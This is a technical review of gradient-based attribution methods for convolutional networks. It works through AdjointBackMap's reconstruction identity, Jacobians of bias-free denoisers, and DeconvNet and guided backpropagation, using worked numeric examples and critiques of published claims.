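This is Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions. In each row of the equation, a score equals the dot product of its gradient and the input. In the small network from the first section, the two scores are (3, −5)·(2, 1) = 1 and (3, 1)·(2, 1) = 7.

Wan and Choe prove the identity one layer at a time. A ReLU's output is always its gate times its input, so for a given image the network reduces to a product of weight matrices and gates. This also holds for a ReLU whose input is exactly zero, because either choice of gate gives the correct output.

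AdjointBackMap computes the Jacobian at x/8 instead of x, then takes the dot product of the map with x. This doesn't change the result, because differentiating f(kx) = k f(x) with respect to x gives k J(kx) = k J(x), so J(kx) = J(x). Dividing an image by 8 divides every sum in the network by 8, which changes no signs and therefore no gates. In the small network, the input (0.25, 0.125) gives the hidden sums 0.125, 0.375 and −0.125. The first two units are on and the third is off, as before, and the gradient of the first score is still (3, −5).

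The scaled input is an artifact of how Wan and Choe derive the method. They begin with a first-order approximation around a blank input, F(x) ≈ J_F(0) x, which they expect to be accurate only for small x. They then look for another point z(x) where the Jacobian makes the approximation exact, and prove that z(x) = kx works for every positive k. The simplest choice is k = 1, which gives the ordinary gradient at the image.

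The identity fails for many other activation functions. At an input of 2, the smooth function tanh has an output of about 0.96, but its derivative is about 0.07, so the input times the derivative is about 0.14. Wan and Choe exclude tanh for this reason. They add that with k = 1 their proof covers any activation function whose derivative is piecewise constant, but that claim is too broad. A ReLU capped at 6 has such a derivative, yet at an input of 8 its output is 6 and its derivative is 0. For the identity to hold, each straight piece of the function must lie on a line through the origin, as it does for ReLU and for Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero.

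The identity also depends on which colour the input represents as zero. In the first paper, x is a normalised image, made by subtracting the dataset's average red, green and blue values and dividing by their standard deviations. A pixel of exactly average colour therefore adds nothing to the dot product, however large its derivative, while a black pixel can add a lot. Taking the dot product with the original photograph would give a different number. Wan and Choe note that the subtracted averages act like a bias when one writes the decision in terms of the original pixels.

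### Five ways to combine the maps

A convolutional layer applies many kernels at many positions, so it has a very large number of backward maps. Wan and Choe define five reconstruction modes, which differ in how many of these maps they add together.

The example network takes images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels. One of its convolutional layers receives 32 channels of 16 by 16 values and has 64 kernels. Each kernel has one 3 by 3 slice of weights for each of the 32 incoming channels. It moves two values at a time across the input, so it is applied at 8 × 8 = 64 positions.

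| Mode | What the mode maps to the input | Number of maps | Dot product with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM4 | One slice of a kernel at one position | 64 × 32 × 64 = 131,072 | The slice's contribution to one unit's score |
| RM3 | One slice, added over all positions | 32 × 64 = 2,048 | The slice's total contribution |
| RM2 | A whole kernel at one position | 64 × 64 = 4,096 | One unit's score |
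| RM1 | A whole kernel, added over all positions | 64 | The sum of the scores in one output channel |
| RM0 | The final layer's weights for one class | 10 | The class's score |

The adjoint is linear, so adding the maps of two outputs gives the map of their sum. Adding the RM4 maps over the 64 positions gives the RM3 maps, and adding them over the 32 slices gives the RM2 maps. Adding over both gives the RM1 maps. In the one-dimensional example, the maps of the second kernel at its two positions add up to (6, −3, −2, 1). Its dot product with the input is −2, the sum of 3 and −5.

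RM2 and RM0 yield the ordinary gradients of a hidden unit's score and a class score. Unlike a plain gradient, RM4 splits a unit's map by the channels of the previous layer. If a unit responds to a striped cloth, for example, its RM4 maps could show which earlier channel carried the response and from which pixels. Each map has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries, so the RM4 maps of this one layer contain about 400 million numbers for a single image. Wan and Choe needed roughly 200 gigabytes of memory to produce some of their figures.

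RM1 is harder to interpret because it adds up the scores before the ReLU. Both papers connect it with global pooling, a step near the end of many networks that averages each channel over all positions, but in the networks they test, a ReLU comes between the last convolution and the pooling. In the one-dimensional example, the scores 3 and −5 add up to −2, and RM1 gives the map (6, −3, −2, 1). After a ReLU, the scores would be 3 and 0, which add up to 3, and the map would be (6, −3, 0, 0).

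The class maps of RM0 are therefore not sums of RM1 maps. To build a class map from the last convolutional layer, one sums the RM2 maps of the units that are on, weighting each by the final layer's weight for the class divided by the number of positions.

### Biases and batch normalisation

A bias breaks the scaling rule. If a unit computes wᵀx + b, doubling x doubles only the first term. Most networks have biases, so the first version of the method doesn't apply to them.

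Wan and colleagues restore the rule by treating the biases as inputs. They collect all the biases of the trained network into a vector b and attach it to the image. Each unit then receives its own bias as one more input, with a fixed weight of 1. The computation is the same as before, but in terms of the extended input (x, b) the network has no biases. Doubling the image and the biases together doubles every score, so the earlier argument applies and gives

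c = ⟨x, J_x* w⟩ + ⟨b, J_b* w⟩

Here J_x contains the derivatives of the patch with respect to the pixels, and J_b its derivatives with respect to the biases. The backward map now has two parts, one shaped like the image and one with an entry for each bias. (If the unit has a bias of its own, one adds that at the end.)

Suppose the first hidden unit of the small network has a bias of 1. For the input (2, 1), the unit's sum rises from 1 to 2, the hidden values become (2, 3, 0), and the first score becomes 4·2 − 3 = 5. No gate has changed, so the pixel part of the map is still (3, −5), which contributes 3·2 − 5·1 = 1. The derivative of the score with respect to the bias is 4, so the bias contributes 4·1 = 4, and the two contributions add up to the score of 5.

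The rule J(kx) = J(x) now holds only if the biases are scaled by the same factor as the image, and Wan and colleagues divide both by 8. Dividing only the image could turn hidden units on or off. If the small network's only bias were 0.5 on the third hidden unit, that unit's sum at (2, 1) would be −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so it would be off. At (0.25, 0.125), with the same bias, the sum would be −0.125 + 0.5 = 0.375, so the unit would be on and the gradient of the first score would change from (3, −5) to (1, −3).

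Batch normalisation needs one more step. After training, it subtracts a fixed mean μ from each channel, divides by a fixed standard deviation, multiplies by a learned factor γ and adds a learned constant β. Since all of these numbers are constants, they can go into the weights and bias of the preceding convolution:

w′ = γw / √(σ² + ε) and b′ = β − γμ / √(σ² + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. For example, let γ = 2, μ = 3 and β = 1, and let the square root be 4. Batch normalisation turns a sum of 5 into 2·(5 − 3)/4 + 1 = 2. In the merged layer, the weights are half as large and the bias is 1 − 6/4 = −0.5, so the result is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. Wan and colleagues rebuilt their networks this way and confirmed that accuracy did not change.

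The extended input makes the arithmetic exact, but part of each score is no longer assigned to any pixel. In the example above, four of the five points come from a bias, so a picture of the pixel part does not show them. One of the networks that Wan and colleagues test has 384 biases after merging, each applying to a whole channel. Full-gradient methods also assign the bias credits to positions in the image.

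### Numerical tests

Both papers test the identity on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they compute the scores of the ten classes and of the units in every convolutional layer after the first, both by running the network and by taking the dot product of the backward map with the input. They then count how many of the dot products are within 1% of the network's values.

| Paper | Network | Biases | Accuracy | Units within 1%, in the worst layer | Computing time |
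|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and Choe | VGG7 | None | 85.6% | Over 99.99% | 30 hours |
| Wan and Choe | Fixup-ResNet20 | None | 90.3% | Over 99.99% | 335 hours |
| Wan and colleagues | VGG7 | From batch normalisation | 89.5% | 99.991% | 25 hours |
| Wan and colleagues | ResNet20 | From batch normalisation | 91.6% | 99.976% | 778 hours |
| Wan and colleagues | ResNet20-Fixup | Ordinary | 91.2% | 99.991% | 625 hours |

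VGG7 is a small, plain convolutional network, and the others have residual connections. Fixup sets a residual network's initial weights so that it can train without batch normalisation. ResNet20 uses Leaky ReLU and the other networks use ReLU. Wan and colleagues repeated their test on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Accuracy on it was between 63.2% and 68.8%, and over 99.97% of units in every layer were again within 1%.

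The few larger errors are most likely due to rounding. The programs stored numbers with about seven significant digits, and the two calculations add the same terms in different orders. The error is relative to the true score, so a tiny discrepancy counts as a large error when the score is close to zero. In ResNet20, the share of units within 1% falls from 99.9999% in the first layer tested to 99.978% in the last convolutional layer, which is consistent with rounding errors building up with depth.

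The computing times are high because the test covers every unit, which for ResNet20 meant about 3.3 billion scores. The times for the second paper come from the first version of *AdjointBackMapV2* (Wan and Choe, 2021). Checking the identity itself would take much less computation if x were pushed forward through the Jacobian, which yields Jx for all the units of a network in a single pass, and the result were compared with their scores. This would not test the code that produces the maps.

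### Exact reconstruction and meaning

Wan and Choe acknowledge that their class maps resemble gradient saliency, but maintain that the two methods have different theoretical origins and that saliency does not reproduce the score. The finished saliency map indeed does not reproduce it, because the map contains absolute values. For the first score of the small network, the absolute values are (3, 5), and their dot product with (2, 1) is 11 instead of 1. But the signed gradient from which Simonyan and colleagues made their map is the same vector as the RM0 map, so in a network without biases it reproduces the score just as exactly. Wan and Choe rescaled their own maps and took absolute values to display them, so their pictures cannot reproduce the score either.

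The exact match follows from the architecture, so it holds even for a network with random weights and for units that play no part in the classification. The low errors therefore confirm that the proof and the program are correct, but they are not evidence that the network has learned anything sensible or that a person can learn something from the map.

Reproducing the score does not single out one map either. For any image x with score s, the vector s·x/‖x‖² also has dot product s with x. For the small network's first score this vector is (0.4, 0.2), and 0.4·2 + 0.2·1 = 1. This map is a dimmed copy of the image, so a picture of a ship would produce a map that looks like a ship. It would look far more convincing than a gradient, but it contains no information about the network except the score. The gradient also predicts the scores of nearby images. At (2.1, 1), the first score is 3·2.1 −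 5·1 = 1.3. The gradient gives exactly this value, while the copy of the image gives 1.04.

Wan and Choe use a different test to criticise guided backpropagation, a method that changes the backward rule for ReLU. They took a photograph of a dog and a cat that the classifier VGG16 labels "Boxer", and computed its guided-backpropagation map. When they gave this map to VGG16 as input, the network labelled it "Balloon". They argue that if the map showed the features behind the first label, the network should have labelled it "Boxer" too.

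This test treats the map as an image, although a backward map is a set of weights on an image. Using the map as the input changes the gates, and the result depends on how the network behaves on inputs unlike any photograph it has seen. AdjointBackMap's guarantee concerns the dot product of the map with the original image and doesn't ensure that the map would pass such a test. Wan and Choe do not report what label a network gives to one of their own maps. Still, the "Balloon" result shows that one shouldn't read a guided-backpropagation map as a cut-out of the object that the network recognised.

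Wan and Choe's broadest conclusion is that the networks make decisions in a way that is significantly different from human vision. They base this on the appearance of the maps. The map of the "ship" score for a picture of a ship shows neither a ship nor its outline, and two pictures of ships have very different maps. The conclusion may be true, but the maps are weak evidence for it. They show derivatives, which can be grainy because of strides, pooling and switching gates. They also can't be compared with human vision, because nobody has a corresponding map of how a person's judgement would respond to a small change in each pixel.

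### One linear region

A single map shows much less about where the network's decision changes than the name "effective decision hypersurface" suggests. For a score c with the map h, Wan and Choe consider the set of inputs v for which ⟨h, v⟩ = c. This set is a hyperplane, on which the score keeps its present value as long as the gates do not change. The proof in the first version of *AdjointBackMapV2* makes this limit explicit by dividing the inputs into regions according to which units have positive or negative sums. The Jacobian is constant only within each region.

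The boundary between two classes is the set of inputs where their scores are equal. Under the small network's maps at (2, 1), the second class's score exceeds the first's by ⟨(0, 6), x⟩ = 6x₂. These maps therefore put the boundary on the line x₂ = 0, with the second class scoring higher above it.

This is correct only where x₁ is larger than the absolute value of x₂. The small network has four regions with different gates, and across all of them the second class wins only when both pixels are positive. The true boundary is therefore an L formed by the positive halves of the two axes. Applying the maps from (2, 1) at (−2, 1), for example, gives the second class a lead of 6. But only the third hidden unit is on at (−2, 1), so the actual scores are 6 and −3, and the first class leads by 9.

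The boundary of a real classifier has many such pieces, and the maps at an image describe at most one of them. If the image is far from the boundary, the maps may not describe any of it, because gates can switch before the decision changes. Satkiewicz and colleagues more carefully describe a deep network as an affine operator (a linear map plus a constant) that depends on the input.

### Adversarial images

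Wan and Choe propose that this dependence on the input explains adversarial examples. Two images that look the same to a person can set the gates differently and so have very different maps, which an attacker can exploit.

In their first experiment, they changed a picture of a horse in steps that followed the gradient until the network labelled it "dog". Each step was 0.04 in normalised units, or about 2 of the 255 brightness levels. They did this for both VGG7 and Fixup-ResNet20. The class maps of the original and altered images differed clearly, and differences appeared as early as the second convolutional layer.

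The paper also gives the numbers needed to test the explanation. If h(x) is the map at the original image and δ is the change to the pixels, then the change in a score is

f(x + δ) − f(x) = ⟨h(x), δ⟩ + ⟨h(x + δ) − h(x), x + δ⟩

The first term is the effect the attack would have if the map stayed the same, and the second is the effect of the change in the map. Wan and Choe computed the dot product of the original map with the altered image, which includes the first term but not the second. They did this to show that only the new map gives the right scores, and it does. The table compares these values with the true scores for three of the ten classes.

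| Network | Class | True score of the altered image | Score if the map had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG7 | Horse | 9.61 | 7.97 |
| VGG7 | Dog | 9.73 | 9.65 |
| VGG7 | Cat | 8.73 | 8.76 |
| Fixup-ResNet20 | Horse | 6.50 | −19.94 |
| Fixup-ResNet20 | Dog | 10.48 | −0.44 |
| Fixup-ResNet20 | Cat | 10.36 | 7.73 |

For VGG7, the original map already puts "dog" first. If the map had stayed fixed, "dog" would have led the correct class, "horse", by 1.68, but it actually led by only 0.12, so the change in the map helped "horse". The same happened in Fixup-ResNet20, where "dog" would have led "horse" by 19.5 but actually led by 4.0. The original map for that network puts "cat" first, so the change in the map did affect which wrong class won. But in both networks, "horse" would have lost by a wider margin if the map had not changed. This is only one picture, but it counts against the explanation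 that the paper draws from it.

In the second experiment, Wan and Choe made nine altered versions of the horse picture, each aimed at a different wrong class, and computed the map of the "horse" score for each. For VGG7, the changes had lengths between 2.2 and 5.5, compared with 58.9 for the image. They plotted the maps with t-SNE, a method that arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close, and concluded that the maps are far apart. But t-SNE does not preserve distances and spreads out even very similar points, so a plot of ten maps cannot show how much they differ.

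The third experiment compared adversarial changes with random ones. Wan and Choe added 50 scaled-down adversarial perturbations and 50 samples of Gaussian noise to the horse picture. The "horse" maps varied more among the adversarial images. The comparison is fair only if the two kinds of perturbation are about equally large. Wan and Choe state that both have the same mean and variance, but their figures are inconsistent with this. The lengths listed for the VGG7 perturbations imply a variance of about 0.0050 per pixel value, but the stated variance of the noise is 0.000025, the square of 0.0050. The figures for Fixup-ResNet20 have the same discrepancy. Wan and Choe seem to have mistaken a variance for a standard deviation. If the experiment used the stated values, the noise for VGG7 was about 14 times weaker than the full-strength adversarial perturbations. Scaling those down narrows the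 gap, but Wan and Choe kept only versions strong enough to change the label. Larger perturbations switch more gates, so the adversarial maps could vary more for that reason alone.

A more general problem with the explanation is that adversarial examples can occur even when the map doesn't depend on the input. A linear classifier has the same map for every image, but small changes can still fool it. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs and weights with an average magnitude of 0.01. Moving every input by 0.04 in the direction that raises the score adds 0.04 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 1.2 to it, because thousands of tiny effects add up.

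It is not sufficient either, because ReLU networks trained to resist adversarial attacks also have gates that switch with the input, so their maps also vary from image to image. Robust and ordinary networks might differ in how much their scores change within a small distance of an image, which depends on both the size of the gradients there and how they vary. Testing this would require comparing the two kinds of network under perturbations of the same size, but Wan and Choe's experiments include only ordinarily trained networks.

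## Bias-free denoisers: backward maps that can be read as filters

A denoiser is a network that takes a noisy image and returns an estimate of the clean one. Each output pixel has its own score, and its backward map gives the weight of each input pixel in that score. In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019), Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues found that these maps look like sensible averaging filters when the network has no biases. AdjointBackMap's maps satisfy the same reconstruction identity but are much harder to interpret, so exact reconstruction alone can't explain why a denoiser's maps are readable.

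### A weighted average for every output pixel

In the standard setting, a noisy image y is a clean image x plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ at every pixel. Training minimises the mean squared difference between the output f(y) and x. A ReLU network with biases computes f(y) = Jy + b, where J and b depend on which units are on. Mohan and colleagues removed every additive constant, including those in batch normalisation, which leaves

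f(y) = Jy, or for output pixel i, fᵢ(y) = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ yⱼ

The weights are row i of the Jacobian, which is the backward map of that pixel.

A two-pixel denoiser shows how the filter weights adapt to the input. Its three hidden units have weights (3, −5), (−5, 3) and (1, 1), and their values after ReLU are h₁, h₂ and h₃. The first output pixel is h₃/2 + (h₁ − h₂)/8 and the second is h₃/2 − (h₁ − h₂)/8. At the input (6, 4), only the third unit is active. The output is (5, 5) and both rows of the Jacobian are (0.5, 0.5), so the network averages away the small difference. At (8, 2), the first unit is also active. The output is (6.75, 3.25) and the rows are (0.875, −0.125) and (0.125, 1.125). Each output pixel depends mainly on the corresponding input pixel, which preserves most of the edge.

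Mohan and colleagues saw the same behaviour in trained networks. In a flat region, the weights spread over the surrounding pixels. Near an edge, they stay mostly on the same side as the pixel being denoised, so the average doesn't blur the edge. The weights sum to one, although some are negative. With more noise, the weights cover a larger area, because averaging more pixels cancels more noise, but they still follow the boundaries between regions.

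The Wiener filter, the classical linear denoiser, also widens with noise, but it has the same shape everywhere in the image. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) argues that any reasonably capable denoiser must be able to use pixels at least as far away as those this filter uses.

Removing biases does not force the weights to sum to one. At (8, 2), the rows of the two-pixel network's Jacobian sum to 0.75 and 1.25. The trained networks learned weights that do sum to one, so brightening the whole image by a small constant brightens the output by the same constant. *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) describes a design that builds in this property by also requiring each convolution to map a constant image to itself.

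Like AdjointBackMap's maps, the weights hold only until a gate switches, a limit that Mohan and colleagues also stress.

### Rows and columns

The rows and columns of a denoiser's Jacobian are all images. A backward pass computes row i as Jᵀeᵢ, where eᵢ is the image with 1 at pixel i and 0 elsewhere. This row shows which input pixels affect output pixel i. A forward derivative computes column j as Jeⱼ, which shows which output pixels input pixel j affects.

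The row and column often look alike, but they can differ, even in sign. At the input (8, 2), the two-pixel network's Jacobian has the first row (0.875, −0.125) and the first column (0.875, 0.125). Brightening the second input pixel therefore darkens the first output pixel, but brightening the first input pixel brightens the second output pixel. One needs the row to explain how the network computed an output pixel.

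### Singular values and the signal subspace

The singular value decomposition describes all the rows together. It writes the output as

f(y) = Σₖ sₖ ⟨vₖ, y⟩ uₖ

The network measures how much of the pattern vₖ the noisy image contains, multiplies that amount by the singular value sₖ, and adds the pattern uₖ, scaled by the result, to the output.

Mohan and colleagues computed this for ten natural images of 40 by 40 pixels with noise of σ = 50 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Most of the 1,600 singular values were close to zero, so the network discards most of what is in the noisy image. The patterns with larger values resembled features of the clean image, while those with values near zero had no visible structure.

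The effective dimension d = Σₖ sₖ² measures how many patterns survive. It equals the energy of the noise that passes through J, divided by σ². On average, d fell roughly in proportion to 1/σ. The clean image lay almost entirely in the space spanned by the first d patterns. These spaces were also nested, with the space for the lowest noise level containing more than 95% of those for higher levels. As noise increases, the network therefore mostly drops patterns instead of switching to new ones.

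If most of the error is noise that passes through the denoiser, the mean squared error is about σ²d, which is proportional to σ because d is proportional to 1/σ. Doubling σ then doubles the error, whereas it would quadruple the error of a projection onto a fixed space. The measured errors fit this prediction, although the calculation ignores any damage to the clean image.

### Unseen noise levels

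Removing the biases also improved denoising at noise levels absent from training. Mohan and colleagues trained DnCNN, a denoiser with 20 convolutional layers, on noise with σ between 0 and 10. At σ = 90, the ordinary version performed poorly and the bias-free version matched the best methods. They found the same pattern in three other architectures and with several training ranges, using 68 test images. In the ordinary networks, the constant b was small within the training range and grew rapidly outside it.

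The scaling rule f(ky) = k f(y) explains part of this. A bias-free network's output for an image with σ = 90 is nine times its output for the same image divided by nine, which has σ = 10. The division brings the noise within the training range but also reduces the picture's contrast to a ninth. The rule doesn't guarantee good results on such faint pictures, and Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully explained the generalisation. Removing biases didn't help with unseen amounts of blur.

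Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, applied the idea to a newer architecture with 0.82 million parameters and trained it on noise up to about σ = 64. At σ = 200, the output's mean squared error was still about 18 times lower than the noisy input's. Markou tested a single trained network and no version with biases, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of removing them.

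### Why an optimal denoiser has a symmetric Jacobian

For the best possible denoiser, the difference between rows and columns disappears. The function with the lowest mean squared error is the average of all clean images that could have produced y, weighted by their probability, E[x | y]. Let p₀ be the density of clean images and g the density of the noise. The density of noisy images is then

p(y) = ∫ p₀(x) g(y − x) dx

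The gradient of the Gaussian g(y − x) with respect to y is g(y − x)(x − y)/σ². Differentiating under the integral gives

∇p(y) = ∫ p₀(x) g(y − x) (x − y)/σ² dx = p(y) (E[x | y] − y)/σ²

Dividing by p(y) and rearranging gives Miyasawa's formula, also known as Tweedie's:

E[x | y] = y + σ² ∇log p(y)

Differentiating once more gives the Jacobian of the optimal denoiser,

J = I + σ² ∇²log p(y)

The last term is a matrix of second derivatives, which is symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. So J equals its adjoint Jᵀ, and each row equals the corresponding column. The two-pixel network's Jacobian is not symmetric at (8, 2), so the network can't be optimal for any collection of images at a fixed noise level.

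Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, also derive the equivalent form

J = Cov[x | y] / σ²

The weight of input pixel j in output pixel i is thus proportional to how strongly their clean values vary together, given the noisy image. This explains the filters' shapes. In a flat region, the pixels share one unknown brightness, so each helps estimate the others. Pixels on opposite sides of an edge have nearly independent brightnesses, so the weight is close to zero.

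Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues (2026) show in *JaRS* that in a flat region, where N pixels share a brightness with prior variance τ², the optimal denoiser gives each pixel the weight τ²/(σ² + Nτ²). With 100 pixels and τ = σ, each weight is 1/101 and the weights sum to about 0.99.

The derivation assumes noise that is independent and equally strong at every pixel. For noise with a covariance matrix Σ, J is usually not symmetric, but *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) shows that J is still its own adjoint under the inner product aᵀΣ⁻¹b. The derivation also assumes a known noise level, but the networks of Mohan and colleagues and of Markou are blind, so they must infer the level from the image. Even an optimal blind denoiser need not have an exactly symmetric Jacobian.

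### How symmetric trained networks are

Training only approximates the optimal denoiser, and *Regularization by Denoising* (2018) cautions that little can be said in general about the symmetry of approximations. One can measure it without building J. For a random Gaussian image v with variance 1 at each pixel, *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) uses the identity

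‖J − Jᵀ‖² = E‖Jv − Jᵀv‖²

Each sample requires one forward and one backward product.

The evidence on whether J is symmetric in trained networks is mixed. Mohan and colleagues found that uₖ and vₖ were nearly the same wherever the singular value was not negligible, so J was approximately symmetric. Markou, however, measured a ratio ‖J − Jᵀ‖/‖J‖ of 0.93. If the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, this ratio is 0 for a symmetric matrix, about 1.4 for one with random entries and at most 2. Under that norm, a ratio of 0.93 means that the antisymmetric part makes up about 22% of ‖J‖². The two studies use different networks and measures, so we can't tell from them whether the architecture causes the difference.

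*Score-based generative models learn manifold-like structures with constrained mixing* (Wenliang and Moran, 2023) examines the Jacobian's symmetry in more detail, using a network trained on handwritten digits. The network estimates ∇log p(y), which Miyasawa's formula converts into a denoiser. The Jacobian was close to symmetric in directions that make an image less like a digit. In directions that change one plausible digit into another, its left and right singular vectors were misaligned, although they spanned largely the same space. In one example, vₖ followed the outline of a 5 and uₖ resembled the outline of a 6.

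The asymmetry is large enough to matter in practice. Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2024), in *Fast constrained sampling in pre-trained diffusion models*, compared Je and Jᵀe for single pixels in the image generator Stable Diffusion and found noticeably different maps. Je followed outlines and distant relationships better, and they used it to fill in missing parts of images without backpropagating through the denoiser. *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories* (2026) found a small but clearly nonzero antisymmetric part in the Jacobian of a network trained on simulated physical fields.

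### Eigenvectors in diffusion models

Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion generate images by starting from pure noise and repeatedly applying a denoiser. To study what such denoisers learn, Kadkhodaie and colleagues treated J as symmetric, which gives it perpendicular eigenvectors eₖ with eigenvalues λₖ. For a bias-free network,

f(y) = Σₖ λₖ ⟨y, eₖ⟩ eₖ

The denoiser preserves patterns whose eigenvalues in its Jacobian are near 1 and removes those whose eigenvalues are near 0. In a network trained on 100,000 photographs of faces, the eigenvectors were wave patterns that followed the contours of the face and filled its smooth areas, and finer waves had smaller eigenvalues.

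These patterns partly reflect the network rather than the data. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained another denoiser on pictures of disks that varied only in position, size, and the brightness of the disk and background. When there is little noise, an optimal denoiser would keep just five patterns, one for each way the picture can vary. The network's first five eigenvectors closely matched these, but the network also kept waves along the edge of the disk and in the background, which let unnecessary noise through. They also scrambled the pixels of every face in the same way. An optimal denoiser would do as well as on the original faces, since it could unscramble them, but the network did much worse.

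*Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (Yun, Belsten and colleagues, 2026) traces contour-following eigenvectors to specific connections in a much simpler denoiser. The denoiser's Jacobian factors as ΦJ_zΦᵀ, where the columns of Φ are small edge-like features. A change in the pixels passes through Φᵀ to the features, spreads among the active ones through J_z, and returns to the pixels through Φ. Training produced strong positive connections between features along a common line, so a change to one segment spreads along the contour.

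Computing the full Jacobian of a large diffusion model takes a lot of computation. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) estimates the Jacobian's ten leading eigenvectors using only forward passes, by repeatedly applying J to trial images. Among three models trained on ImageNet, those that generated better images had larger leading eigenvalues, even though all three had nearly the same denoising error. Training that strengthened the leading responses improved the generated images, and so did training that suppressed responses to random changes.

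Low row sums can also be a sign that a model is copying from its training images. Mahajan and colleagues trained a diffusion model on faces, with the same watermark pasted into 10% of the pictures. Row sums had a median of 0.97 in ordinary generated images but 0.48 inside a memorised watermark, where the output depends less on the noisy input. In Stable Diffusion, the medians were 0.88 for ordinary images and 0.41 for copied regions. Very predictable backgrounds can also have low sums, so a low sum does not prove copying.

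### Why a classifier's maps are harder to read

A denoiser's backward map is easier to interpret than a classifier's partly because it starts from an output pixel with a known position. Its weights relate input brightness to output brightness, so a viewer can compare the map with an ordinary local average. A classifier's map starts from a class score, which has no position, and combines evidence for and against the class from the whole image.

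Training probably matters more. If an output pixel gives an irrelevant input pixel the weight w, the noise in that pixel adds w²σ² to the expected squared error. With w = 0.1 and σ = 50, this is 25 squared brightness levels for a single useless pixel. Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which Kadkhodaie and colleagues use to analyse denoisers, expresses the pressure on the whole Jacobian. For an image with D pixels,

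mean squared error = E[2σ² tr J + ‖y − f(y)‖² − σ²D]

The trace, tr J, is the sum of the eigenvalues, so the first term grows with every pattern the network lets through. The second term shrinks as the output gets closer to the noisy image. Minimising the error therefore removes sensitivity that doesn't help to recover the picture.

Ordinary classifier training has no comparable penalty. The networks of Kim and colleagues stayed sensitive to a corner filled with random values, with almost no loss of accuracy. A classifier also receives one label per image, whereas a denoiser receives a correct value for every pixel. Strided layers can leave grid patterns in a classifier's gradients, but they don't by themselves make maps unreadable. One of the denoisers that Mohan and colleagues examined has strided layers, and its filters still follow the image. None of these studies compares maps from the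 same architecture trained on both tasks, which would be the most direct test of this explanation.

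## DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation also work back from a score to the pixels one layer at a time, but each replaces the derivative of ReLU with its own rule. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced DeconvNet about a month before Simonyan and colleagues published gradient saliency. Guided backpropagation followed a year later and combines the rules of DeconvNet and gradient saliency.

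Both methods can produce much clearer pictures than the gradient. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) compared several methods on a trained classifier and concluded that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest view of the features important to the classifier's decisions. Later work found that much of this sharpness comes from the image itself and that the maps barely depend on the chosen class.

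### Tracing one activation back to the pixels

To see which pattern in an image caused a hidden unit's response, Zeiler and Fergus run the image through the trained network and record the position of the maximum in every pooling window, which they call a switch. Then they choose one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and repeat three steps for each layer down to the input.

DeconvNet first unpools, sending each value to the position stored in its switch and putting zeros elsewhere. It then rectifies the result, replacing negative values with zero. The rationale is that ReLU never outputs a negative number, so a reconstruction of its output shouldn't contain one either. Finally, it filters the rectified values with the layer's own kernels, flipped vertically and horizontally. The last filtering step yields an array with the shape of the image.

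DeconvNet starts from the activation's value, whereas a gradient starts from 1. This doesn't change the pattern, because multiplying the starting value by a positive number multiplies the whole map by the same number.

Zeiler and Fergus applied the method to an eight-layer ImageNet classifier. For a random selection of channels, they found the nine strongest activations in the validation images and displayed each one's map beside the corresponding image patch. Units in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Units in the third layer responded to textures, such as mesh, and to text. Units in the fourth layer were more class-specific, and some responded to dogs' faces and others to birds' legs. Units in the fifth layer responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in many poses. The nine patches for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little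 in common, but the maps showed that it responded to grass in the background.

Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to redesign AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Its first-layer kernels covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. Its second-layer maps contained aliasing, a false regular pattern that appears when a layer samples an image too sparsely. They attributed this to the first layer's stride of 4, so they reduced the stride to 2. They also reduced the first-layer kernels from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7. The top-5 error on the validation images fell from 18.1% for their copy of AlexNet to 16.5%.

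This result was useful, but it doesn't show that the maps describe individual units correctly. The new network also had denser connections in three later layers, which may account for part of the gain. Some of the aliasing may have come from the visualisation, since a strided layer can create a grid in the backward pass.

Zeiler and Fergus tested the maps by sliding a grey square over a photograph and recording the activity of the strongest channel in the fifth layer. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the map. The map therefore marked the right location, although a plain crop of the photograph would pass the same test. The experiment also showed that the strongest channel is not always the most important to the classifier's decision. In a picture of a car, that channel responded to text on the bodywork, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

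### Networks without max-pooling

The switches are DeconvNet's only source of information about where things are in the image. Without max-pooling, a unit's map is the same for every image, apart from its overall brightness. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, had this problem with a network that used stride-2 convolutions instead of pooling.

DeconvNet still gave clear patterns for the first three layers of this network, but no recognisable structure for higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues explain that a unit in a high layer responds to many different patterns, so no single picture can represent it. The method needs a particular image to select one of those patterns.

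Guided backpropagation passes a value back through a ReLU only if the unit was on during the forward pass and the value is positive. A negative value belongs to a unit that lowers the activation under study, and Springenberg and colleagues wanted to exclude such units from the visualization.

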